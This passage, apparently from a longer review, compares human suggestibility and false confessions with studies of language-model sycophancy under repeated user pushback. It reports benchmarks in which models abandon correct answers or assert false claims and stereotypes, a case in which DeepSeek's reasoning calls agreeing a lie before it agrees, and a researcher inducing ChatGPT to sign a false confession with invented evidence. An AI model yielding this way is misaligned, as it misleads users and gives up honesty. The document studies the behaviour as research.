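In 2006, Dutch police questioned a mother, Kim V., about the killing of her two small children. After several long interrogations she confessed, then retracted, saying she had confessed only so that she could attend their cremation. A court acquitted her in 2007, but the prosecution appealed, and the three experts in the appeal disagreed about whether her suggestibility was relevant. If her explanation was true, the confession was compliant, so her compliance score would have been more informative than her suggestibility score.

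### Other reasons some people are more vulnerable

Youth is one of the best-established risk factors for false confession. Kassin and colleagues describe two Chicago boys, aged seven and eight, who confessed to a murder they could not have committed. In a forbidden-key experiment, participants aged 12–13 and 15–16 signed a confession more often than those aged 18–26, especially when the experimenter presented false evidence. By 15 or 16, young people do about as well as adults on simple tasks in calm conditions, but they do worse when upset or excited, as most people are during an interrogation.

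Disabilities and mental illness can also make people vulnerable. A suspect with an intellectual disability may not understand his rights or the consequences of his answers. One with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder may blurt out something incriminating, or say "I don't know" so often that the police become suspicious. Someone with a history of abuse or other trauma may find it harder to cope with pressure.

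The British case of David MacKenzie may be the clearest demonstration of individual vulnerability. He confessed to killing two elderly women and to other crimes he could not have committed. In an experiment, he also confessed to a fictitious murder. The courts overturned his convictions for killing the two women, partly because the other confessions had destroyed his credibility.

### What researchers measure in models

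Three measures describe how a model responds to pushback:

- **Flip rate:** the share of its correct answers that it changes to wrong ones.
- **Recovery rate:** the share of its wrong answers that it changes to correct ones.
- **Round of the first flip:** the number of pushes it takes before the model first abandons a correct answer.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user disputes every answer once, and the model changes 8 correct answers to wrong ones and 10 wrong answers to correct ones. The flip rate is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%, and the recovery rate is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. The model's accuracy rose from 80% to 82%, although changing 18% of its answers may sound like weakness.

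Many studies report only how often answers change overall, which they call the flip rate. Huang and Zhang (2026) object in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that this measure treats corrections and capitulations alike. Shift has the same problem.

They also point out that models sometimes change their answers without any pushback. To allow for this, they resend each conversation without the user's objection and subtract the changes that still occur. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed up to 26% of its answers on some arithmetic problems without any objection. The Gudjonsson scale has no such control. Everyone hears the criticism, so some of a person's Shift may be changes they would have made anyway.

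The average round of the first flip can also mislead, because it leaves out conversations in which the model never flips. Suppose that in 100 conversations of three rounds each, the model first flips in round one in 10 conversations, in round two in 9 and in round three in 8. The average first flip comes after 1.9 rounds, which suggests that the model gives way easily, although it never flips in 73 of the conversations. The per-round risk, which is the share of conversations without an earlier flip in which the model flips that round, is more informative, and it stays at about 10%.

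### Matching the scores

| Measure in a model | Closest score on the scale | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Shift | Shift also includes corrections and changes to neutral questions |
| Recovery rate | Shift | Shift also includes new mistakes |
| Round of the first flip | None | The interviewer criticises the person only once |
| Agreement with a false claim in the first question | Yield 1 | The user hasn't pushed back yet |

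Shift is the closest match for most pushback tests because in both cases someone criticises the answers without offering evidence. The resemblance is strongest when the user only expresses doubt, as in "Are you sure?" A user who says "No, it's one in three" is also suggesting a particular wrong answer, which is similar to asking a misleading question.

This difference affects which models seem most likely to give way. Huang and Zhang tested both kinds of pushback on moral questions and ranked ten models by how much each kind changed their answers. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01, although different wordings of the same kind of pushback gave similar rankings, with correlations above 0.8. A model that gives in to a user's opinion may therefore resist simple doubt, much as people with high Yield scores need not have high Shift scores. But the parallel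 is loose, because the models were given the opinion after they had answered, and the two rankings were more similar when the models had to answer yes or no.

The best counterpart to Yield is a test with no pushback. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls a model suggestible if its confidence in a claim rises just because the claim appears in its context. For example, a model that knows nothing about an actor might give a 60% chance that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that he was born in 1990.

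Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 trivia questions. For each question they collected ten possible answers, asked the model separately how likely each was to be correct, and added up the results after correcting for answers that overlapped. The sum should not exceed 100%, but it often did, and it tended to be higher on questions the model had got wrong. This fits the part of Gudjonsson and Clark's model of suggestibility that concerns uncertainty. Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that the behaviour may be partly rational, since a user who mentions a claim gives some reason to believe it.

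People's confidence was not significantly related to their Shift scores, but the models Huang and Zhang tested were far more likely to change an answer after a mild expression of doubt if their answers to that question had already varied, which suggests uncertainty. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first comes from comparing people and the second from comparing questions put to the same model. Someone with an average Shift score might still change mostly the answers they were least sure of.

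### Where the match fails

The scale tests people's memory of a story they have just heard, while most pushback tests use general knowledge questions or problems. A model that wavers on a logic puzzle can work through it again, but a person who has forgotten a detail of the story can't recover it by reasoning.

Giving a model the story wouldn't remove this difference, because the model could consult the text in its context before every answer. The German students were in a somewhat similar position, since they could read the story as often as they liked before the questions. Their average Yield 1 was 1.4, compared with 4.6 for the British public, who heard the story once. Hein and colleagues think being able to reread the story helped the students, but they also had a written "I do not know" option, which may have made the misleading questions easier to reject.

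The online versions also show that written criticism can make people change their answers without an interviewer in the room. Average Shift was 1.8 among the German students, 4.3 in an English online study, and 5.3 in a Japanese one. The English and Japanese averages are higher than the British public's 2.9 in face-to-face interviews, but the samples are too different to show that written criticism works better.

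Psychologists can test a person only once or twice before the person learns how the test works. Each score rests on 20 questions, and the same Shift score might reflect a stable trait or just how the person felt that day. Huang and Zhang, by contrast, could replay identical conversations about 760,000 times across eleven models, none of which remembered the previous attempt. This let them estimate how likely a given model was to change its answer to a given question, which nobody can do for a person. However, eleven models are a very small sample for studying individual differences, regardless of the number of replays.

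No published study seems to have given the Gudjonsson scale to a language model. *Susceptibility to influence of large language models* comes fairly close. It compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by a model, but it tested a different effect, in which people find a statement more believable because they have seen it before. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) put the model in the interviewer's place. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, they showed 200 people a crime video, had chatbots question some of them about it, and measured the people's false memories.

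The scale would be easy to run on a model, but the result would be hard to compare with a human score. Researchers would need a new story, in case the published ones were in the model's training data, and would have to decide whether to leave the story in the context during the questions. They would also need a control group of people who answer the questions twice without criticism, to match the control that Huang and Zhang used for models.

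## Do language models give way gradually or at the first push?

When a user keeps repeating the same wrong answer, most language models that give way do so at the first push, but when the user brings a new argument each time, models go on giving way for ten rounds or more. Researchers can track this from round to round because they can save every reply and rerun the same conversation as often as they like. They can't track how a suspect's risk of confessing changes from hour to hour.

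### From one push to five

Philippe Laban and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, the FlipFlop experiment, in 2023. They asked ten models questions with known answers and challenged each answer once. The models often switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a trivial challenge, but the experiment couldn't show whether a second challenge would have any further effect.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong et al., 2025) extended the test to five rounds with a benchmark called SYCON-Bench. In one part, the model defends an assigned position in a debate while the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement. In the other two, the user asks questions that assume a stereotype or a false claim, then works through a fixed sequence of arguments. One score, *Turn of Flip*, records the round in which the model first abandons its position, and another,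 *Number of Flips*, records how often it changes sides.

*FIGS* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, points out two weaknesses in this design. The user never gives a good reason to change, so a model that ignores all reasons would get a perfect score. The judge labels each reply separately, so it misses a model that concedes a little more each time without changing sides, the pattern we would expect if models wear down gradually. The models in both early studies are also out of date.

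### What decides whether a model concedes

Yang and colleagues ran their scripted three-push test on eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, using 200 questions. The first push was mild ("Hmm, I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X"), the second was firmer, and the third asked the model to say plainly that the answer was X.

They ran every question under 13 conditions. In one, the user sent only these three messages. In the others, each message opened with an extra sentence, either a bad argument, such as a claim to twenty years of expertise, or an expression of emotion. Two other models judged every reply, and the main analysis used only the replies on which both models agreed. Three people checked 120 of those replies, and their majority verdict matched the models' verdict on 118.

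| Kind of question | Example | Last reply endorsed the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | The capital of France (the user says Lyon) | 1.3% |
| Easy logic puzzles | One clue rules out the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Simultaneous equations | Four to eight unknowns | 6.4% |
| Unknowable quantities | The exact number of stars in a distant galaxy | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Abortion law | 13.1% |
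| Hard logic puzzles | It takes several clues to rule out the user's answer | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath or a slow walk tonight | 77.0% |

The figure for equations comes from adding up the results for each model. The models had their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

The kind of question mattered far more than any other factor. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict which conversations would end in agreement, then removed one factor at a time. With every factor included, their measure of fit was 0.523. Removing the kind of question lowered it by 0.485, removing which language model was used lowered it by 0.139, and removing the kind of pressure lowered it by only 0.009.

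To find out why hard puzzles are different, they calculated the smallest number of clues needed to prove the user's answer wrong. In one puzzle, a single clue gives the Swede's colour as white, which is enough to refute a user who says it is red. Refuting the claim that the Dane owns the dog takes four clues from the same list. Models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, and in 48.0% when 12 or 16 were needed. For some models, the rate rose abruptly. GLM-5.2 went from 13.2% at four clues to 66.7% at eight, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near zero through eight clues and reached 29.7% at 12.

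The equations suggest that what matters is how hard the user's claim is to check, not how hard the problem is to solve. Solving eight equations is laborious, but substituting the user's numbers into one of them will usually expose a wrong solution. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems with its reasoning switched off, yet its last reply endorsed the wrong solution in only 1.2% of conversations. (It had endorsed that solution at some point in 27.6% of them, so the check often came late.)

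Answering correctly before the pushback gave models little protection by itself. When a model correctly answered a hard puzzle that it usually got wrong, it then gave in to the user in 38.6% of conversations, about as often as when it had started with a wrong answer (34.7%). On puzzles it could usually solve, it gave in 3.0% of the time. The students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, by contrast, made far fewer errors once they had written down and signed their own answers. The 38.6% figure comes from only 70 conversations, and two models account for most of the concessions.

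The effect of maximum reasoning fits this account. It raised the share of hard puzzles that Claude Sonnet 5 solved before any pushback from 69.9% to 100%, and the share that GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 24.4% to 98.1%. Concessions on these puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On personal choices, where there is nothing to work out, Claude Sonnet 5 still endorsed the user's preference in 25.2% of conversations, down from 44.2%, and GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed (91.0% and 89.6%).

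Overall, adding extra sentences to the pushback did not make the model agree more often. Plain repetition led to agreement in 15.0% of conversations, bad arguments in 12.9% and emotional appeals in 13.2%. Claiming that everyone else agreed worked slightly better than plain repetition (17.4%), while telling the model that disagreeing meant it didn't care about helping worked worse (9.1%).

### The risk at each push

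The main analysis covers 18,631 conversations in which the model had not already given the user's preferred answer. In 2,453 of them, the model endorsed that answer in its last reply. Yang and colleagues report that 84.0% of these concessions began at the first push, 9.3% at the second and 6.6% at the third. These figures are enough to calculate the risk of conceding in each round.

| | First push | Second push | Third push |
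|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations still holding out | 18,631 | about 16,570 | about 16,340 |
| Concessions that began here | about 2,060 | about 230 | about 160 |
| Per-round risk | 11.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

If the second push had been as likely as the first to produce a concession, it would have produced about 1,800 concessions instead of 230. Taken at face value, these figures show that the chance of a concession fell after the first push, whereas wearing down would have raised it.

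However, more than half of the 2,453 endorsements were of personal choices, which made up 9% of the conversations. If someone asks whether to take a bath or a walk and then says they'd prefer the bath, a model that replies "have the bath" hasn't conceded anything false. For every model, at least 92% of these endorsements began at the first push. With personal choices excluded, the risk of endorsement is about 4.6% at the first push and roughly 1% at each of the next two. The risk is still highest at the first push, but by a factor of about four rather than eight.

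The figures also leave out models that gave way but later withdrew their endorsement. Models endorsed the user's answer at some point in 16.5% of conversations, but still endorsed it at the end in only 13.2%. Among conversations with a clear verdict on every reply, 2,785 included an endorsement after the first or second push, and the model had withdrawn it by the end in 573 of those. On questions with a known answer, the model returned to that answer in only 23% of withdrawals.

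This matters most for GPT-5.6 Luna on the hard puzzles, where it endorsed the wrong answer at some point in 59.8% of conversations but in its last reply in 12.5%.

Yang and colleagues do not report when the withdrawn concessions began. If all of them began at the second push, the risk of giving way at that push would be about 5% instead of 1.4%. Excluding the personal choices, it would be a little over 4%, almost the same as at the first push. That extreme case is unlikely, but the published totals can't rule it out.

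Even if the average risk of giving way really does fall from one push to the next, the fall could come from a mix of fragile and firm conversations, as with the pliable and firm suspects. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of giving way at every push in 5% of conversations, and a 0.7% chance in the rest. Among conversations where it has not yet given way, the average risk is then 4.7% at the first push, 1.5% at the second and 0.9% at the third, which is close to the pattern without personal choices.

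The pushes' different wording also makes their effects harder to compare. Later pushes were more direct, which might have made them more effective, but only the first gave the model new information, by revealing which answer the user preferred. A model that treats the user's opinion as evidence has little reason to change its answer when the user repeats that opinion. The experiment also stops after three pushes, so it can't show whether a model that keeps its answer through all three would keep it through thirty.

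### One push can have different effects

Huang and Zhang pushed back only once per conversation, so they didn't test the effect of repetition. They did find that questions can differ as much as in the invented example. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing view on a moral question, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict more often than without pushback. The increase was 91.7 percentage points on ten questions where its earlier answers had been divided, and 17.5 points on questions where all 21 earlier answers had agreed.

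A first push can also make a model do work it skipped the first time. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies without pushback, but in 70–91% after four of the six polite kinds of pushback that Huang and Zhang tried. Most of those recalculations ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the pushback was a confident opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. If a model has just rechecked its work, a second push may have little further effect.

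Uncertainty doesn't explain every concession. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a single challenge made a small model, Qwen3-4B, abandon 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned at least 90% confidence. Another small model, OLMo-2 7B, abandoned 12.8% of such answers.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* makes the much stronger claim that sycophancy compounds as AI systems go through more rounds of feedback, but its experiment did not test the effect of repeated challenges. Six older models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. In the pushback conditions, the user challenged each judgment only once. In a further condition, the user asked the model to list reasons on both sides but did not disagree with its judgment.

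The numbers in that study aren't quite consistent either. It reports that contradiction raised the share of reviews that models called genuine by 12.8 percentage points, but its results for the six models average about 11.2. It also reports that contradiction turned 19.4% of judgments from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. Unless the models happened to start out more accurate in that condition, accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, but the study reports a fall of 6.3.

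Models with built-in reasoning shifted about as much as the others in this study. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding on puzzles, because a model can prove by reasoning that a puzzle answer is wrong, but it can't prove that way that a stranger stayed at a hotel.

### When models give way late

Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, put 60 models from 13 companies through nine uncomfortable conversations. Each had four user messages, written in advance and increasingly insistent. A model "folded" if any of its replies gave up the position that Parikh thought it should keep. When it folded depended on what the user wanted:

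| What the user wanted | When models folded |
|---|---|
| A doctor's note for a day they weren't ill | 94% of folds came in the first reply |
| Fake customer reviews | 79% came in the first reply |
| Agreement that 5 × 9 = 54 | 43% came in the first reply |
| Approval for leaving nursing school | About 80% came in the third reply |
| Approval for quitting a job to day-trade | All came in the third or fourth reply |

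The last two rows may be weaker evidence of wearing down than they appear. In the nursing conversation, the user first announces that she is leaving in her last semester to run an online shop, then explains why. She doesn't ask, "Can you just be happy for me?" until her third message, and every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model gave way at that point in both of its runs. The models may have been responding to the new request rather than to the accumulated pressure of three messages.

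The folds were also often mild. In 87% of those about nursing school, the model took back its warning without endorsing the plan. Parikh accepts that many readers would find this reasonable, since the model had already warned the user twice.

The arithmetic conversation is closer to an interrogation because the user, who claims to teach maths, repeats the same false statement throughout and becomes contemptuous. More than half of the folds came after the first reply. Parikh reports the timing only as shares of the folds, so the risk of folding in each round is unknown. The user's growing contempt might also matter more than the repetition.

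Many of the 60 models are old. Newer models folded less often, and so did more capable ones. The correlations between fold rate and a general index of capability were −0.64 and −0.69 in the two sets of conversations. Release date and capability were too closely linked for Parikh to tell which one mattered.

### Ten rounds and more

The closest test of pure repetition over many rounds is by He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*. They asked multiple-choice questions, then sent the same short message nine times: "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". They mainly tested GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now old. On mathematics questions, "You are wrong" lowered each model's accuracy by about 12 percentage points between the first answer and the worst round.

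Accuracy can fall for many rounds without the model becoming any weaker. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct before a push, *k* the flip rate and *c* the recovery rate. After the push, the share of correct answers is

*a′* = *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy, with a flip rate (*k*) of 10% and a recovery rate (*c*) of 5%. Its accuracy falls to 73% after one push, 67% after two and 44% after nine, although the chance of losing a correct answer is 10% every time. If the pushes continue, accuracy settles at *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*), which is 33% here. *Room to Reconsider* derives the same expression for a single push. A push lowers a model's accuracy if it is above this level and raises it if it is below.

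He and colleagues estimated fixed rates from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. For "Think again", the predictions for the tenth answer were off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a much harder set of questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% accuracy and rose by about 2 points, since lucky changes are common when nearly every answer starts out wrong.

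These results suggest that accuracy could keep falling without a rise in the flip rate. They are weaker evidence that the rate stayed constant for each question, because the model could have produced the same average by switching repeatedly on some questions and never on others. He and colleagues also checked for "model fatigue" by asking Gemini 1.5 Flash the same questions nine more times without any pushback. Its accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so a longer conversation alone had little effect.

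*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), which used more varied pressure, suggests by contrast that models tend to give way after several challenges rather than at the first. It followed nine older models through up to eight challenges, including misleading claims, rudeness, appeals to experts and pretended agreement, and kept only conversations that began with a correct answer. In 88 of the 140 conversations set aside for testing, the model later gave a wrong answer, on average in round 5.7.

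If the risk were constant, it would have to be about 11.6% a round for 88 of 140 conversations to fail within eight rounds, and the average failure would come in round 3.9, earlier than it did. Li and colleagues likewise describe the risk as accelerating. As with suspects, a rising average risk is better evidence of wearing down than a falling one, but the risk may have risen because the pressure changed. Abrupt changes between one user message and the next were strongly associated with failure, so the models may have been failing when the user switched tactics.

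*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the longest test of current models, used another language model to play a sincere but mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The simulated user had to bring a new argument every turn and could adapt it to the model's last reply. Half of the conversations began with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the other half with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. The paper counted a model as having "collapsed" when it asserted the false claim or the stereotype as a general truth.

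Tang and colleagues report how many of 100 conversations had collapsed by turns 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The average risk of collapse per push can be calculated from those totals, excluding conversations in which the model never stated the correct position.

| Model and topic | Pushes 1–4 | Pushes 5–9 | Pushes 10–14 | Pushes 15–24 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, false facts | 15.0% | 32.2% | 10.6% | 2.8% | 97% |
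| DeepSeek V4 Pro, false facts | 14.1% | 13.7% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, false facts | 12.1% | 8.1% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, false facts | 6.5% | 6.0% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stereotypes | 12.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, stereotypes | 8.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stereotypes | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 21% |
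| GPT-5.6 Terra, stereotypes | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 20% |

The last column includes the few conversations that the other columns leave out. Some of the risks for later turns are based on very few conversations. After turn 10, for example, there were only seven false facts on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had not given way.

Most of these models' collapses came later than the first push. On false facts, the average timing shows that collapses in the first five turns were spread fairly evenly over the four pushes. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on no stereotypes within five turns but on 20% of them by turn 25, so a test that stopped after three or four pushes would have given it a perfect score on stereotypes.

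In most rows, though, the risk falls as the conversation goes on. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest exception, because its risk on false facts more than doubles after the fourth push. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stay almost level on false facts for nine pushes, even though the conversations most likely to collapse end early, so something may have been raising the risk in those that remained. A likely cause is new arguments aimed at the model's last reply. Tang and colleagues found that scripts written in advance produced substantially fewer collapses than their adaptive user did.

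The two studies also differ on how often models give up facts, but they tested very different kinds of facts. Yang and colleagues used facts like the capital of France, which a model is very unlikely to get wrong, while Tang and colleagues used facts that many people would be unsure of, such as how a traffic light detects a car. Tang and colleagues also found that models weakened their position in 44.3% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, more than for any other tactic, whereas adding emotion to the fixed scripts had no further effect. Their simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering.

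DeepSeek V4 Pro finally agreed at turn 12 that traffic lights weigh cars, but its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a correction that never appeared in the reply. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed. This looks more like a compliant confession than an internalized one, and unlike the deference on hard puzzles, it doesn't come from lacking an answer. Some of the verdicts need caution because Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own. A human checker agreed with its verdict on 88 of 100 turns.

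Other experiments suggest that the pattern varies with the model and the kind of pressure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 20-step task in which models repeatedly chose to keep waiting or to eat, and no one disputed their answers. The risk of giving in stayed nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini, was highest in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaked both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B.

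*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that repeated pressure was no more effective than a single push for the two models with the clearest comparison. Grok 4.2's reasoning went along with the user in 37.1% of cases under a single push and 10.9% over several turns. Appeals to authority were more effective than social pressure on the first push, but less effective when the user kept pushing.

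### Is "worn down" the right description?

When a user gives a language model the same wrong answer three times, most models that give way do so the first time, usually because they can't check the claim. The few later concessions can be explained without any loss of resistance, so "worn down" is a poor description of these models. People can behave similarly in the laboratory, where most students in the doctored-video experiments signed a confession at the first request.

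Gradual wearing down is more plausible in longer conversations. Current models that hold firm for five turns may still give way by the fifteenth, so a persistent user can get a false answer that a short test would miss. But the longest test changes the argument at every turn. If a model withstands nine bad arguments and accepts the tenth, the first nine may have worn it down, or the tenth may have worked on its own.

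Researchers could separate these explanations by taking the argument that finally succeeded and using it as the first push in a new conversation. If it works just as well there, the earlier rounds only gave the questioner time to find it. The earlier rounds made the model more likely to give way if the argument works much better after nine failed ones. None of these studies reports that comparison. It would be impossible with a suspect, who would remember the earlier questioning.

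## Does a model respond to false evidence and repetition as a suspect does?

In April 2026, The Intercept reported that ChatGPT had confessed to a crime it could not have committed. Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had spent a weekend trying the Reid technique on it. He accused the chatbot of hacking into his email and sending text messages to his contacts. Threats and bargaining did not produce a confession, but lying about evidence did.

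### The interrogation of ChatGPT

The conversation went roughly like this:

1. Heaton made the accusation, and ChatGPT denied it.
2. He bargained, saying that things would go better if it admitted what it had done. ChatGPT still refused. Amanda Knox, in *A Chatbot’s False Confession*, quotes one of its replies: "I won't produce a false confession." (Italian police questioned Knox herself for 53 hours over five days after her roommate's murder in 2007.)
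3. He lied. He found the name of a real employee of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and claimed this person had told him about a flaw in the code that let ChatGPT into his email. By Heaton's account, ChatGPT replied that the accusation was impossible but that it couldn't prove his claims wrong.
4. He drafted a confession, asked ChatGPT to sign it, and reworked the wording until it agreed.

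According to the final statement, OpenAI's investigation had concluded that "an OpenAI system associated with this ChatGPT session" sent the texts because of an architectural flaw. ChatGPT accepted this conclusion and offered to help the technical team.

*ChatGPT Confesses to a Crime It Didn't Commit* (2026), a post on the legal blog Lowering the Bar, argues that ChatGPT's statement counts as a confession. It compares the statement to a man saying that he robbed a bank "due to an architectural flaw". But that man admits he did it, whereas ChatGPT's statement is more like a man accepting the bank's finding that somebody in his household did. A prosecutor would certainly use that, though the man hasn't described doing anything.

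ChatGPT's statement, like Peter Reilly's "it really looks like I did it", is an inference. Reilly later described the killing, but ChatGPT did not describe breaking into anything.

The clearest falsehood, in the statement's first few words, is that OpenAI had investigated. A user had only claimed to have heard from an employee. ChatGPT could truthfully have replied that if OpenAI's engineers had found such a flaw, it had no way to rule it out. Instead, it left out the "if", which makes the statement a concession in the sense used for pushback tests.

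This is one reported conversation, and the report doesn't include a transcript, the version of ChatGPT or the number of drafts it turned down. The journalist, Radley Balko, discloses that he is a fellow at the centre where Heaton is academic director. Heaton also ran no control, such as opening a new conversation with the lie to see whether the earlier threats had mattered, or crediting the same claim to a stranger instead of an OpenAI employee. People often ask ChatGPT to help with wording, so it may have treated the draft partly as an editing job.

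Some later versions of the story are wrong. *ChatGPT Just Confessed to Murder It Couldn't Commit*, by Landes, describes a police interrogation about a decades-old homicide. Heaton is not a police officer, and he chose hacking as the crime because he couldn't plausibly accuse software of murder.

### If a chatbot confesses, is everyone vulnerable?

Saul Kassin told The Intercept that ChatGPT lacks many of the things that make people confess falsely, such as stress, fatigue and lost sleep. "If ChatGPT can be induced into a false confession, then who isn't vulnerable?" he asked.

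A chatbot has weaknesses that most people don't, so the argument can't treat it as a person with some of the weaknesses removed. Developers train models on human preferences, which can favour agreement. ChatGPT also could not look up whether the employee had said anything, whereas an innocent person usually has some idea of where he was at the time of the crime. It had far less reason to hold out, because signing had no consequences for it, while a suspect who signs may spend decades in prison. Nothing in the experiment supports The Intercept's description of ChatGPT as "hyper-rational".

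The conversation suggests that a system can accept a false accusation without being tired or afraid. This was already known about people, since well-rested students have signed false statements after a few minutes in a laboratory. Stress and fatigue may still matter when they are present.

Heaton said he could tell ChatGPT "was struggling" with the conflict between what it knew and what he claimed. Lowering the Bar objects to describing ChatGPT as struggling or knowing, on the grounds that such systems don't have feelings or know things. Explaining the conversation doesn't require settling that question. A claim the model couldn't check had entered its context, supposedly from someone who would know.

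### When it is reasonable to take someone's word

People learn most of what they know from others, and it is usually sensible to accept a claim from a well-placed source. An OpenAI engineer could know about a flaw that leaves no trace in a conversation. But a model is mistaken if it treats a user's report of what an engineer said as if the engineer had said it.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds of such a flaw are about 1 in 10,000, and the engineers would report a real flaw 90% of the time but report a nonexistent one by mistake only once in 100,000 cases. A genuine report from them then makes the flaw 90% likely. Now suppose a user would pass on a true report just as reliably, but when there is no flaw, one user in 1,000 would make the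 story up as a joke or a test. The user's report makes the flaw only about 8% likely.

These numbers are invented, but they show why false evidence can convince someone who is reasoning fairly well. The mistake is trusting the source too much, as Reilly did with the polygraph.

This is informational influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, so a model should give way more often when it is unsure of its own answer and when the claim comes from a better source. Both predictions hold, although uncertainty has a smaller effect than one might expect.

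### How much uncertainty explains

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. They first asked each question 100 times (50 times for GPT-5.4, the most advanced of the seven) and recorded how much the answers varied. Their measure is *entropy*,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of replies that chose each option. If a model always gives the same answer, *H* is 0. If its replies divide evenly between two answers, *H* is 1, and between four answers it is 2.

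They then gave the model a shorter version of the question, with one correct and three wrong options. After the model chose, they suggested a new wrong answer and asked it to choose between the new answer and its original one.

| Average switch rate, seven models | Same answer every time | Answers varied | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 26.6% |
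| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 12.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 19.2% |

Models were clearly more likely to switch when their answers had varied. GPT-5.4 switched on 5.5% of the economics questions it had answered consistently and 21.9% of those where its answers had varied, but on diagnosis the difference was only 1.4 percentage points (16.6% and 18.1%). Suggestions the model had found plausible also worked better than implausible ones.

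The paper's title rather overstates this result. Excluding every question on which a model showed any uncertainty lowers the average switch rate by only two or three percentage points, leaving 80% to 93% of the original rate, depending on the subject.

Guo and colleagues call this remainder "pure sycophancy" and compare it to normative influence. I don't think their experiment shows that. In the main test, the second message only asked the model to consider an alternative, and nobody claimed to believe it. A model that switches in response may be treating the mention of a new option as a hint, or following an instruction to reconsider. Giving the same answer 100 times also doesn't quite show that a model is certain, since a model with a 3% chance of answering differently each time would still give 100 identical answers about one time in 20. They also counted every switch to the new option,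 including switches away from wrong answers.

### Who is supposed to have said it

Guo and colleagues also tested attributing the same suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists, which generally made models more likely to switch. On economics questions, the attribution raised the switch rate of three models even when they had been certain, but it affected GPT-5.4 only when that model's answers had varied.

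Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, varied the speaker's rank more finely. They gave three small models questions from the American medical licensing exam, each followed by a one-line hint that someone thought the answer was, say, B. The hint was always wrong, and only the person credited with it varied. A board-certified physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15%, 29% and 34% in the three models, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. In one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, the first-year student's hint changed 68 answers, a third-year student's changed 117 and a chief resident's changed 291.

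The paper says its accuracy figures cover only questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, but it gives the accuracy without a hint as about 60%, when it should be 100%. If the figures really cover all the questions, the physician made the models lose between about 43% and 75% of their correct answers, rather than 66% to 85%, but the effect is large either way.

It is harder to say whether it is a fault. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right, a physician 85% and a first-year student 40%, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If the model thinks the answer is A and the physician says B, B is almost four times as likely to be right. If the student says B instead, A is more than twice as likely to be right. A sensible model would follow the physician and ignore the student, which is roughly what these models did. They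 did badly because the experimenters made the physician wrong every time. An experiment with physicians who were right as often as real ones would show whether the models trust them too much.

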